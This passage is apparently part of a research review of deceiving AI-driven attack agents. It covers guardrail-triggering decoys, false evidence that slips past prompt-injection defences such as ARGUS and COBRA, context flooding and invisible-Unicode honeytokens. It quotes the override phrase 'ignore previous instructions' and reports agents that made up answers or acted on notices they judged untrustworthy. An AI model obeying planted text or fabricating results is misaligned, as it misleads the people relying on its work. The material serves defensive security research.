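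The drop is too large to be noise, but there is some doubt about its cause because the clean account had no decoy, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the decoy and the trigger. A decoy with harmless text would have been a better control, although one harmless secret among many probably wouldn't have stopped Opus 4.8 every time. Tracebit also didn't test OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Fable or models with their safety training removed.

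The trigger can stop an agent if the model reads the text and refuses to continue, or if the company serving the model blocks the request. In one example from Tracebit, a DeepSeek run ends with an error message about risky content. An unattended agent has trouble escaping such a block because the offending text is still in its context at the next step. But an attacker who hosts DeepSeek's model privately avoids the provider's filter, though the model may keep its own safety training.

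A trigger could also stop the defenders' own AI agents, so Tracebit suggests choosing strings aimed at models that the organisation doesn't use. It also suggests encoding the text in base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, so that it won't alarm a colleague who opens the secret. In early tests, models that readily recognised the encoding decoded the string and triggered it about 90 percent of the time. The strings also need upkeep, because guardrails behave differently from one model version to the next, as Tracebit's *Context Bomb Canaries and AI Posture*, which announces the commercial version, warns.

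### Are guardrail triggers prompt injections?

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues class guardrail triggers as model exploitation rather than prompt injection, and mark only the technique of changing the agent's role as requiring injection. The security writer Bruce Schneier does count guardrail triggers as prompt injection. In *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026), he describes Tracebit's strings as prompts that direct the model to do something its guardrails forbid. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) also calls the technique prompt injection.

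The test classifies Schneier's two examples differently. The first is an order to provide steps for making inhalable anthrax. An agent that never treated text in data as a request would have nothing to refuse, so the payload is an injection if the refusal depends on the request. The second is a mention of the "Tank Man" of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. If a filter reacts to the subject alone, the trigger works without an injection. CHeaT's question about explosives is closer to the anthrax order than the paper's classification suggests, at least when the model refuses because it treats the question as a request for help.

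Tracebit's results can't show how much each mechanism contributes. The researchers often did better by combining the sensitive subject with standard injection phrases, such as a note telling the agent to ignore previous context. The effective phrases varied by model.

Attacks on systems that look up documents before answering provide evidence that a trigger can work without an instruction. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such systems refuse harmless questions by planting one document for each question. An older method, MutedRAG, plants an instruction to forget the question and focus on something like building a bomb. Their own method, TabooRAG, plants a document that presents the subject of the question as risky or restricted, without telling the model to refuse. To block a question about someone's identity, for example, the document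 might invent a court order protecting that person.

The tests covered both methods on nine models, with 200 questions from each of three collections. With the small, older Llama 3 8B, MutedRAG's orders caused refusals on 68 to 75 percent of the questions, depending on the collection. With GPT-5.2, they caused refusals on only 2.0 to 5.6 percent, while TabooRAG's documents caused refusals on 68.5 to 94.5 percent. GPT-5.2 was good at ignoring the irrelevant order but still applied its safety rules to a false description of the situation.

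TabooRAG's documents also carried over between models. Those written to block Llama 3 8B blocked GPT-5.2 on 83.3 percent of the questions in one collection, which Li and colleagues attribute to developers training their models to refuse similar things. This makes the need for tailored strings in Tracebit's study look less fundamental. But TabooRAG writes each document to match a known question, and the system only has to answer once. A defender doesn't know exactly what an attack agent will be working on when it opens a file, and has to stop it in the middle of a long task.

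Schneier's main objection is that guardrail triggers work only on agents that have guardrails, and it applies whether the triggers exploit a structural weakness or inject an instruction. He expects more attackers to use models without guardrails as running a model locally becomes more common. Tracebit has no results that address this. The decoy would still raise an alarm when an agent without guardrails read it, but the defender would have only the short head start that the trigger was meant to extend.

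### The same payload with and without an injection

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested whether an agent is more likely to believe a false statement when it is also ordered to accept it. In the injection versions, a statement such as "There are no vulnerabilities on this host" followed a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The versions without injection put the statement in an ordinary wrapper, such as a note from Mike in IT or the conclusion of a security audit. They averaged the results over four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) and 17 kinds of planted data, including web pages, file names and login banners.

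The injection helped with false claims that a host was secure and with guardrail triggers, but it lowered the defence success rate for most other techniques. The model or the service running it often recognised the template as manipulation and either refused or gave a cautious reply that identified the trap. A line about ignoring previous instructions is out of place in a settings file, where a version number would be normal, and it casts suspicion on whatever follows.

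The exceptions probably have different explanations. A false lead already fits the agent's goal, so an order to follow it does little except make the lead look suspicious. The claim that a host has no flaws is meant to make the agent give up, and extra pressure may help there. A guardrail trigger is meant to cause a refusal, which would make other payloads fail.

The scoring may overstate how much misinformation suffers as a defense. If an agent refuses to process a false version number, the trial counts as a failure because the number never enters the agent's notes, even though the agent has stopped, at least for that step. A defender who only wanted to halt the agent might be satisfied with that result.

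A smaller experiment with GPT-4o, using some of the most effective techniques and hiding places, gives exact figures and a less one-sided picture.

| Technique | Success without injection | Success with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding the agent with false leads | 83.2% | 57.6% |
| Distorting text with special characters | 72.2% | 79.2% |
| Slowing the model with bulky data | 69.2% | 72.7% |
| Triggering safeguards | 32.6% | 70.7% |

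Here the injection made only the false leads less effective. It more than doubled the success of guardrail triggers, which suggests that much of their effect on GPT-4o came from the injection and not from the sensitive content alone. Overall, payloads with an injection succeeded 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.3 percent for those without, but the higher figure includes the technique of changing the agent's role, which always uses an injection.

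That advantage disappeared when the agent received a simple reminder designed to protect it from injected instructions. The success rate fell to 55.7 percent for payloads with an injection and rose to 71.6 percent for those without one.

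## Why protection against prompt injection does not stop false evidence

That reminder is the simplest of many protections against injected instructions. Developers built stronger ones for legitimate agents, such as assistants that read email or pay bills, and an attacker can add many of them to a harness. Most of these protections control which text an agent may obey. False evidence usually gets past them because it contains no instructions.

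The roles are reversed in the tests below, which use legitimate agents. An attacker plants the text, and the agent's developer tries to protect the agent. A high attack success rate in these tests therefore suggests that a defender could deceive an attack agent.

### What each protection checks

One defense against prompt injection is to train the model to rank its sources of instruction, so that an order from the user outweighs one on a web page. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) explains that this training teaches the model to give more weight to text whose position or markers identify it as trusted.

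Filters use a second LLM or a small classifier to look for signs of an injection, and block or remove what they find before the model acts on the text. Some developers only change the prompt, for instance by putting markers around tool output or by repeating the user's request after it.

Isolation splits the agent into two models. The planner writes the whole plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. A second, quarantined model then reads the untrusted content and returns values that the plan needs, such as a price or the position of a button. A web page can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never receives the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control flow integrity. The guarantee doesn't cover data flow, meaning the values that fill in the steps or decide between branches.

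Other protections compare the agent's actions with the user's request. ToolFilter uses the request to determine which tools the agent should need and blocks the rest. MELON runs the agent a second time with the request hidden. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the data rather than the user.

### A false version number

Suppose an attack agent has all four kinds of protection. It opens a login page whose footer gives the software version as 3.1, which has a known flaw that lets intruders in. The server really runs version 3.4, which doesn't have the flaw, but the defender changed the number in the footer.

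Training the model to rank instructions doesn't help, because a version number isn't an instruction. The filter doesn't flag the footer, which looks ordinary. The planner wrote its plan without access to the page, but the plan includes reading the version and trying an exploit if that version is vulnerable. The quarantined model correctly reports the version on the page as 3.1, which triggers the exploit step. The final check approves the exploit because it matches the operator's order to break into the server. The agent then attacks a flaw that doesn't exist, even though it treated the page strictly as data and followed no instructions in it.

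*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, in which the planted text remains data but the agent copies an untrusted value into a command it trusts. The paper concludes that a protection must also check the value.

### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

A developer could respond by limiting how much untrusted text can affect the agent's actions. This works for a request like "send $500 to this account", which already contains everything the agent needs, but not for "pay my latest electricity bill", because the agent has to get the amount and the account from the bill.

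Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, define such context-dependent tasks formally. Let q be the user's request and Cₜ = (c₁, …, cₜ) everything the agent has read that can affect its next decision. The correct next action is

aₜ = π(q, Cₜ)

where π stands for the way the agent chooses. In the first example, q alone determines the action. In the second, the agent needs Cₜ, so anyone who can change the right item in Cₜ can change what the agent does. If the agent ignores Cₜ, it is safe from the lie but can't pay the bill.

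Of the 41 papers on defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 34 proposed methods that base decisions only on the user's request, so they can't handle tasks of this kind. The usual benchmarks didn't reveal this problem because, in all five that the review examined, the request already determined the right action, and a defence could score well by suppressing everything else.

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Web* that planted text is especially effective when a request is open-ended, because the agent plans its own steps and can work the text into the plan. According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises users to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

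Foerster and colleagues are more optimistic about planning ahead. They argue that computer tasks vary in detail but follow predictable patterns, so a planner can prepare for most situations without seeing the screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan was backup that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, planning ahead kept up to 57 percent of leading models' performance.

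The plans remained vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which false observations make the agent take the wrong branch of its own plan. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan already has a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested 74 attack cases on an ordinary agent and on one with an isolated planner. Isolation hardly helped, as the attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time without it and 89.5 percent with it.

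Their own system, COBRA, cut the rate to zero across all 199 cases. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, COBRA gives each branch a list of permitted destinations and limits on the values it may use. If a critical value is missing from the request and no approved source can supply it, COBRA asks the user.

The result is zero partly because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the agent's action breaks the limits in force at that point, so a lie that leads to a permitted action doesn't count. Planning blind also reduces how many tasks the agent completes. On 361 other tasks, the model Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 percent as an ordinary agent and 38.8 percent under COBRA.

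### AgentPI

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI around context-dependent tasks. It has 200 cases in four settings (banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack) and five types of attack:

- **Action switching:** planted text orders the agent to ignore its previous commands and use a different tool.
- **Delegation exploitation:** the user has told the agent to follow a certain document, and the attacker adds a harmful order to it.
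- **Parameter manipulation:** the user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a fake correction changes the total.
- **Branch divergence:** the user wants a transfer only if the account holds more than $5,000. It holds $100, but a planted description suggests otherwise.
- **Reasoning corruption:** the user asks for a rebate to the client who made the largest payment, and planted text declares the earlier records corrupt and names someone else.

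The first two types of attack rely on orders, and the other three rely mainly on false evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, MELON and Progent (which restricts the agent's use of tools) cut the success of the first two types to almost zero. Against the other three, Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement over no defence. Both tools check whether an action is allowed, and a transfer based on a false balance is still allowed. With Progent, the agent could also complete less than 30 percent of its ordinary tasks.

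GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might have noticed that the record itself listed the balance as $100. But if the attacker had also been able to change that figure, there would have been no contradiction to notice.

### ARGUS

ARGUS checks the evidence behind an action. Weng and colleagues built it as an extra layer around the agent that works in five steps:

1. It derives three limits on the task from the user's request.
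2. It keeps a graph of which text led to which action and what each action returned.
3. It splits each new text into passages and labels them benign or anomalous, depending on whether they fit the task and have support in earlier, trusted context. If a bill adds a charge "per compliance policy" and the agent has never retrieved such a policy, the passage is anomalous.
4. Before an action that changes anything, it traces each detail, such as an amount or account number, back to the passages that support it. If any of these is anomalous, it checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same detail.
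5. It compares the action with the limits from the first step. If either check fails, it blocks the action and gives the agent a hint for another try.

The team tested ARGUS on its own benchmark, AgentLure, which has 320 attack cases of eight types. GPT-4o-mini was both the agent and the auditor.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% |
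| Markers around tool output | 34.7% | 92.5% |
| Warning not to follow instructions in data | 33.1% | 90.0% |
| Repeating the request after tool output | 18.8% | 75.0% |
| InjecGuard, a trained filter | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| ACE, which plans first | 11.6% | 80.0% |
| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and checks for deviations | 8.1% | 80.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% |

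ARGUS gave the best balance of safety and usefulness, and the agent used only 24 percent more tokens. Labelling passages mattered most. Without it, the overall attack success rate rose to 25.0 percent, and the rate for attacks that assert a false condition reached 47.5 percent. ARGUS can stop some false evidence, particularly a false claim added to a genuine document, because the rest of the record doesn't support the claim.

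Weng and colleagues also tested ARGUS against attackers who knew how it worked. They gave the four people who had written the attacks its full design and a trace of how it had handled each case, and the four then rewrote their attacks. The overall success rate rose only to 5.9 percent. Most of the increase came from false messages between agents, whose success rate rose from 2.5 to 15.0 percent. This is encouraging, but the team ran the final rewrites only once, which is a milder test than an automated search over hundreds of attempts.

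In one rewritten attack, the attacker forged a whole invoice, so the only account number the agent could find was the attacker's. ARGUS allowed the payment because every detail of it had support. ARGUS can check whether an action follows from a document, but not whether the document is genuine. Weng and colleagues suggest adding signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons between independent records.

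### Protections that made agents more vulnerable

In the AgentLure results, two of the simplest protections did worse than no protection. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, April 2026) found a similar effect with injected instructions. The study tested nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 576 simulated banking scenarios each, and reported how six protections affected three of the models. The protections were a warning, markers, a repeated request, paraphrasing of the tool output, a keyword filter and a second model acting as judge.

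All six protections made Qwen-3-14B easier to hijack. Attacks succeeded in 81.94 percent of scenarios without protection and in 82.99 to 88.72 percent with it. Markers raised the rate the most. All six also raised the rate for Qwen-2.5-14B, but it was already 97.40 percent without protection, so it could not rise much. The rate for Mistral 7B stayed above 99 percent with and without protection.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the protections distract the model. Some of the increase may be chance, since a filter that removes suspicious text seems unlikely to make a model more obedient. The AgentLure differences are also small. Out of 320 attacks, 19 more succeeded with markers and 14 more with the warning.

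Still, these protections could plausibly backfire against false evidence in particular, because a model that has just learned to distrust commands may treat the rest of the text as safe. This would fit what happened with CAI's markers and with the reminder in CHeaT's experiment.

### Which protections carry over to new attacks

A protection that recognises known wording should fail when the wording changes. One that checks where evidence came from should work better against new attacks, because it doesn't depend on earlier examples of them. The ARGUS results mostly support this. ARGUS held up against rewritten attacks and lowered attack success rates on three older benchmarks, from 38.1 to 5.0 percent, from 19.8 to 1.8 percent and from 40.0 percent to zero.

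Two results don't fit this pattern as well. InjecGuard is a trained filter, yet it more than halved the success of AgentLure's attacks, so its training helped against attacks unlike its training examples. MELON had the lowest attack success rate on AgentLure, even though it doesn't trace evidence and had done little against false evidence on AgentPI. This is probably because it stopped the agent so often. Under attack, the agent completed only 10.9 percent of its tasks with MELON, compared with 38.4 percent with no protection.

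Zhu and colleagues had more success with a classifier that uses the model's internal activity. It caught 97 percent of hijacks of Qwen-3-14B, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. But its training and test cases came from the same four types of attack, all of which used injected instructions.

Another option is to make the agent more suspicious in general. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 196 false notices about payments, login details and schedules. Each model rated a notice's credibility and was then asked to act on it. The models acted on 27 to 99 percent of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. A warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it also interfered with legitimate work. With the warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 7 percent of false notices, down from 29 percent, and on 48 percent of genuine ones, down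 from 89 percent.

These notices asked for an action, so they weren't purely false evidence. Kanaan and colleagues also trained two smaller models on false notices, which helped against real scams the models hadn't seen. The training helped less when the models didn't rate credibility first.

Of the defenses against prompt injection, limits on what an agent can do are the easiest to apply to false evidence, because they don't depend on detecting the deception. OpenAI compares them to a company's cap on the refunds a customer service worker can give, set because some customers will lie. Similarly, if opening a link would send information from the conversation to a third party, ChatGPT either asks the user first or blocks the action.

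### Why attack agents are harder to protect

An operator sends an attack agent to explore a network that neither of them knows. The operator's instructions can't include the software versions, passwords and file paths that later steps depend on, so the agent has to get them from what it observes. To give more explicit instructions, the operator would have to do much of the exploration by hand.

The stronger protections also need something trustworthy to check against. COBRA relies on values from the user and on approved descriptions of the services the agent will use. The operator of an attacking agent has few such values, and the target supplies the descriptions. COBRA could prompt the operator to confirm that the server runs version 3.1, but the operator doesn't know.

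ARGUS would have the forged invoice problem on almost every machine. The operator's order justifies the scan and the scan returns the version number, so ARGUS would probably treat the number as benign. A signature wouldn't help, since it would only prove that the record came from the target's owner, who falsified it.

ARGUS also lets read-only actions through without an audit. An agent opening one folder after another in a tarpit is only reading, so ARGUS would not stop it. None of the 41 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed offered protection against attacks that trap an agent in a loop or use up its resources. Limits on consequences can protect the attacker's own computer from a planted command, but they reduce the time lost only if they include a limit on time or spending.

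The attacker's best remaining option is to look for independent evidence. The agent can compare the version number with the server's behavior, or try the exploit. Unlike a wrong payment, which may be impossible to reverse, a failed exploit does the attacker little harm if nobody is watching. One false version number therefore won't delay an agent for long. False evidence is more useful to the defender when it takes many steps to disprove, or when testing it sets off an alarm.

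## Exploiting limits of context and text encoding

A defender can make false evidence slow to disprove by planting so much of it that the agent has to pick out one real lead from dozens of false ones.

A large amount of text can strain an agent in several ways. If the text doesn't fit in the context window, the harness has to drop something. If it does fit, the model may still use it badly. Newer models have much larger windows and are far better at finding a fact in them, but they still have trouble combining many facts. Even a model that uses the text well needs time and money to read it.

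### Text that no longer fits

GPT-4o, the model behind many of CHeaT's results, had a context window of 128,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra has one of 1,050,000, according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. A defender can therefore no longer count on a few log files to push out what an agent learned earlier. Attackers who avoid commercial services also have access to a larger window, since DeepSeek's downloadable V4 model can take a million tokens.

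Overflow does serious damage. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, measured the effect on BABILong, a test that scatters short facts about people and objects through passages from old books and then asks about them. Cutting three quarters of the text out of the middle lowered GPT-5.5's score from 92.1 to 30.8 percent, because fewer than 1 percent of the shortened samples kept all the relevant facts. Cutting the oldest text, as harnesses often do, can remove needed facts in the same way.

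### Text that fits but isn't used well

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long context than from either end, so a fact can be in the context window and still have little influence on the answer. In July 2025, Hong, Troynikov and Huber reported in *Context Rot* that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. All three researchers work at Chroma, which sells search tools for AI applications.

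Retrieval has improved quickly since then. In MRCR v2, a common test, the model must reproduce its reply to one of eight identical requests hidden in a long conversation. The scores below come from the March comparison *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), published on a personal site, and from OpenAI's September model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
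| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the ongoing problems with long context. If so, defenders can no longer hide a real password from the best models by burying it in other text.

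Tasks that require combining facts are harder. In GraphWalks, a model reads a long list of links between points and must name every point within a certain number of steps of a starting point. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens of links and 79.4 with a million, according to Agentpedia. Opus 4.8 dropped from 85.9 to 68.1.

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested whether eight models could tell if a chain of citations connected two scientific papers, with every citation they needed in the context. When the chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". When asked to count the papers connected to a starting point, half of the models never got the right answer. Higher reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Tran and Saparov conclude that the models often stop searching too early.

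Planning a route through a network is a similar problem, since a password stored on one machine may give access to a second, whose settings name a third. But most attack routes have far fewer than 16 steps, and an agent can save the links to a file and search them with a program.

Models also struggle with long collections of messy documents. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best pass rate at 43.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra, despite its near-perfect retrieval, passed 41.7 percent. Some of the difficulty presumably comes from the medical content rather than the length of the records.

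### Agents in large environments

Most of these tests give the model all the text at once, whereas an attack agent has to gather it. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents that gather their own information, using 15 office tasks such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. It varied the amount of material in the environment, measured by running scripted tool calls to retrieve everything an agent would need to read and counting the tokens. Each agent attempted 75 versions of the tasks at each size.

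| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Part of the decline reflects extra work, since a larger environment contains more courses and emails to process even though the instructions stayed the same. Context overflow also contributed. Opus 4.5 had a context window of 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek V3.2 had one of 130,000, and both made extra tool calls to recover text that the harness had cut. But Gemini 3 Flash failed most of the larger tasks even with a window of more than a million tokens.

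Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most of the agents stopped exploring even though there was more to read. One agent, which had to find products that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200, fetched the first 100, found no match and concluded that there was none. Another read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. An attack agent that made similar mistakes could miss a real flaw or mistype a real password even if nobody tried to deceive it.

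### Choosing text that distracts

Plain filler does little to strong models. Besides cutting text blindly, Arjmandi shortened the BABILong samples by removing only the irrelevant book passages. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.6 to 27.9 percent and Sonnet 4.6's from 32.5 to 42.9 percent. The scores of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed, so the filler hadn't been hurting them much. The samples were at most about 32,000 tokens long, so much longer filler might still affect these models.

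Near-copies of the answer do far more damage than text that only shares its format. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could find a numeric code in its context. Adding up to 100 sentences with codes of the same format but a different label, such as "backup code", left accuracy at 100 percent. Adding sentences identical to the true one except for the number cut accuracy to between 0 and 7 percent. When the context held 50 distractors, making one of them a near-copy lowered accuracy by about a third, and making two near-copies lowered it by about two thirds.

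These losses are similar to what guessing would produce. If two sentences differ only in the number, nothing in the text shows which is correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The result is therefore less informative about models' weaknesses but more useful to a defender, because improving a model's attention wouldn't help it choose.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) also found that content matters more than quantity. It placed irrelevant passages of 1 to 300 tokens in the context and measured how much they lowered the model's internal score for the right answer. The drop levelled off at about 50 tokens, and moving the passage made little difference. Together, these results suggest that a few believable near-copies of a real credential would work better than a thousand pages of irrelevant text.

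CHeaT's flooding technique follows this approach. One payload lists 19 supposed flaws in the system, with a catalogue number for each. PentestGPT added such leads to its notes without assessing whether they were genuine. Flooding had the highest defence success rate of CHeaT's techniques. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues attribute this to the amount of misinformation in a single piece of text.

In CHeaT's GPT-4o experiment, two protections against prompt injection made flooding more effective. Markers around the tool output and a reminder not to follow injected instructions each raised the success rate of flooding without an injection from 83.2 to 100 percent. These figures count leads that entered the agent's notes, and a fast agent might dismiss all 19 leads by running one script, though this would generate a burst of traffic that a defender could notice.

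### CHeaT's task-list test

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested whether a larger context window would protect an agent from flooding. PentestGPT keeps its notes as a list of possible tasks and their status. The researchers gave it a list of about 700 tokens that contained one obviously valuable task, logging in to a server with verified credentials. They then added low-priority tasks based on fake flaws, ports that didn't exist and misleading software versions until the list reached 24,000 tokens, and recorded which task the agent chose after each addition.

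At first, the agent chose the right task every time. After roughly 10,000 tokens, or about 60 tasks, it chose correctly only about 20 percent of the time, even though the right task was still on the list.

In the four models tested, 10,000 tokens took up about 8 percent of the context window of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, 5 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.5 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Running out of context space therefore can't explain the failures. A larger window alone wouldn't have prevented them either, since Gemini also struggled.

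It is less clear what does explain them. The added tasks lengthened the list, but they also gave the agent more options, some of which looked promising. A model might overlook the credentials, or it might notice them and still prefer a well-known software flaw. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to retrieve buried information. To confirm that, they would have needed a second test that lengthened the list with neutral text instead of tasks. If that list had caused no trouble, the problem would be judgement, and better retrieval wouldn't necessarily fix it.

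An agent that picks the right task 20 percent of the time also has a good chance of recovering. Picking at random from 60 tasks would find the right one less than 2 percent of the time. With a one-in-five chance at every choice, the agent would need five choices on average to reach the right task. The flood would delay the intrusion by the time it takes to try four false leads, which could be a few minutes, or several hours if one of them is a large password-guessing job.

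All four models date from 2024, and a current model would probably do better on a list of this length, since 10,000 tokens is now a short document. A defender could respond with a longer list of more convincing leads, but each extra lead must not interfere with the organisation's own staff and tools.

### Text that costs time and money

Text can slow an agent down even when it doesn't confuse the model. In another CHeaT test, PentestGPT read a payload claiming that the system had a vulnerability in its writable files and suggesting a command to find them. The command returned more than 2,000 file names, which stayed in the agent's history and made every later step take 60 times as long.

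The model rereads its history at each step, so a flood of D tokens that stays in the context for k steps adds k × D tokens to process. The work can grow faster still because attention compares each token with all the tokens before it.

Providers now avoid much of this work by caching. They store the keys and values for the part of the input that hasn't changed and reuse them at the next step. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, a million input tokens cost $10 normally, $12.50 when written to the cache and $1 when read back. Suppose the 2,000 file names take up 40,000 tokens and stay in the context for 100 steps. They would cost the attacker $40 without caching and about $4.50 with it. An attacker who runs a downloadable model can use caching too.

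Caching works only while the beginning of the input stays the same. If the harness deletes or summarises old text to make room, the provider must reprocess everything after the change. A flood can also push the attacker into a higher price bracket. In March 2026, Willison noted that OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000, while Anthropic had no such surcharge for its newest models.

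A few dollars per target could matter to a criminal who attacks thousands of networks hoping that a few will pay. The attacker's simplest countermeasure is to limit how much output reaches the model, as HackingBuddyGPT already did when Mantis flooded it with folders. But the agent then misses anything past the limit unless it requests more.

### Summaries, notes and sub-agents

Current harnesses do more than cut text. Zeng and colleagues compared several methods of managing context in environments of 128,000 tokens.

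| Method | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Summarising the history | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Keeping notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

With 75 tasks in each condition, a gap of three points amounts to only two tasks, so deleting and summarising had no clear effect. Calling tools from code helped every model. The agent writes a program that runs the tools and returns only the information the agent needs. Such an agent could search 2,000 file names for the word "password" and read only the three matching lines. This is a serious problem for defences that flood the agent with bulky data, but less of a problem for false leads, because a decoy file called "passwords" would be among the matches.

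OpenAI says that each summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. An attack agent that forgets why an exploit failed may try it again, which helps the defender. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in its coding tool Codex. The model keeps notes across context windows and can search the full text of earlier windows for anything the notes missed. A harness like this largely removes the advantage of pushing a real password out of the window, but it also keeps the defender's planted passwords searchable.

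Models are also getting better at using notes. Anthropic reported that letting its Fable 5 model keep notes in files improved the model's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

Sub-agents help in a different way, because a worker that gets lost in a huge directory needn't fill the planner's context window. But in LOCA-bench, Opus 4.5 scored 34.0 percent by itself and only 26.7 percent in Anthropic's agent harness. The model launched many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, got nothing useful back, had to do the work itself and eventually made up some of the answers. Newer models seem to delegate better. According to the newsletter Natural20, Anthropic found that a team of sub-agents answered 93.3 percent of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, more than any version of the single agent.

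None of these methods lets an agent determine which leads are real. A worker that reports a false flaw in one line saves the planner from reading the log, but it also adds an entry to the kind of list that made PentestGPT fail. Good context management could even help false leads spread by removing the clutter around them.

### Tokens and invisible characters

Defenders can also exploit how text is encoded. Computers store text using a standard called Unicode, which assigns a number to every letter and symbol, and also to characters with no visible shape, such as a backspace or an instruction to join two letters. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. These tokens represent everything in the text, including characters that a person can't see on the screen.

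CHeaT uses this difference to hide information. In one example, a line gives a software version followed by several backspace characters. According to Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, common terminals, browsers and text editors still show the version number, but the model treats the backspaces as deletions and reads only "Software version". In another, a file name contains a soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break at the end of a line. A person can type the first letters and press Tab to complete the name, but the models had trouble reproducing the name and often requested a file that didn't exist. An agent that used a wildcard, which matches any character, could still open the file.

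These tricks contain no instructions, and markers and reminders meant to prevent prompt injection had little effect on them. In the GPT-4o experiment, distorted text without an injection succeeded 72.2 percent of the time with no protection, 69.2 percent with markers and 66.7 percent with a reminder.

An attacker can instead normalise the text by having the harness delete or replace unusual characters before the model reads them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues object that this can damage real information. For instance, the Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a", but removing it would make Russian text unreadable. The objection is weaker for backspaces and other control characters, which rarely belong in a version number or a password. A harness could remove those with little loss of information, or print each one as a visible code, which would reveal the trick to the model.

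### Honeytokens that a model copies differently

An ordinary honeytoken shows that somebody has used a false password, but not whether it was a person or an LLM. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues use what they call asymmetric characters to tell the two apart. Some, including backspace and escape, look normal to a person but change what the model reads. Others, including the soft hyphen and the zero-width joiner, have the opposite effect. If a false password contains such a character, a person and a model may enter different passwords, and the defender can see which one was used.

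The same method works for web addresses. Unicode has invisible "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters. In one of CHeaT's examples, an address ends in invisible tags that spell "_LLM". A person who copies only the visible text visits the plain address, while a model requests the longer one, so the web server's log shows which kind of visitor came.

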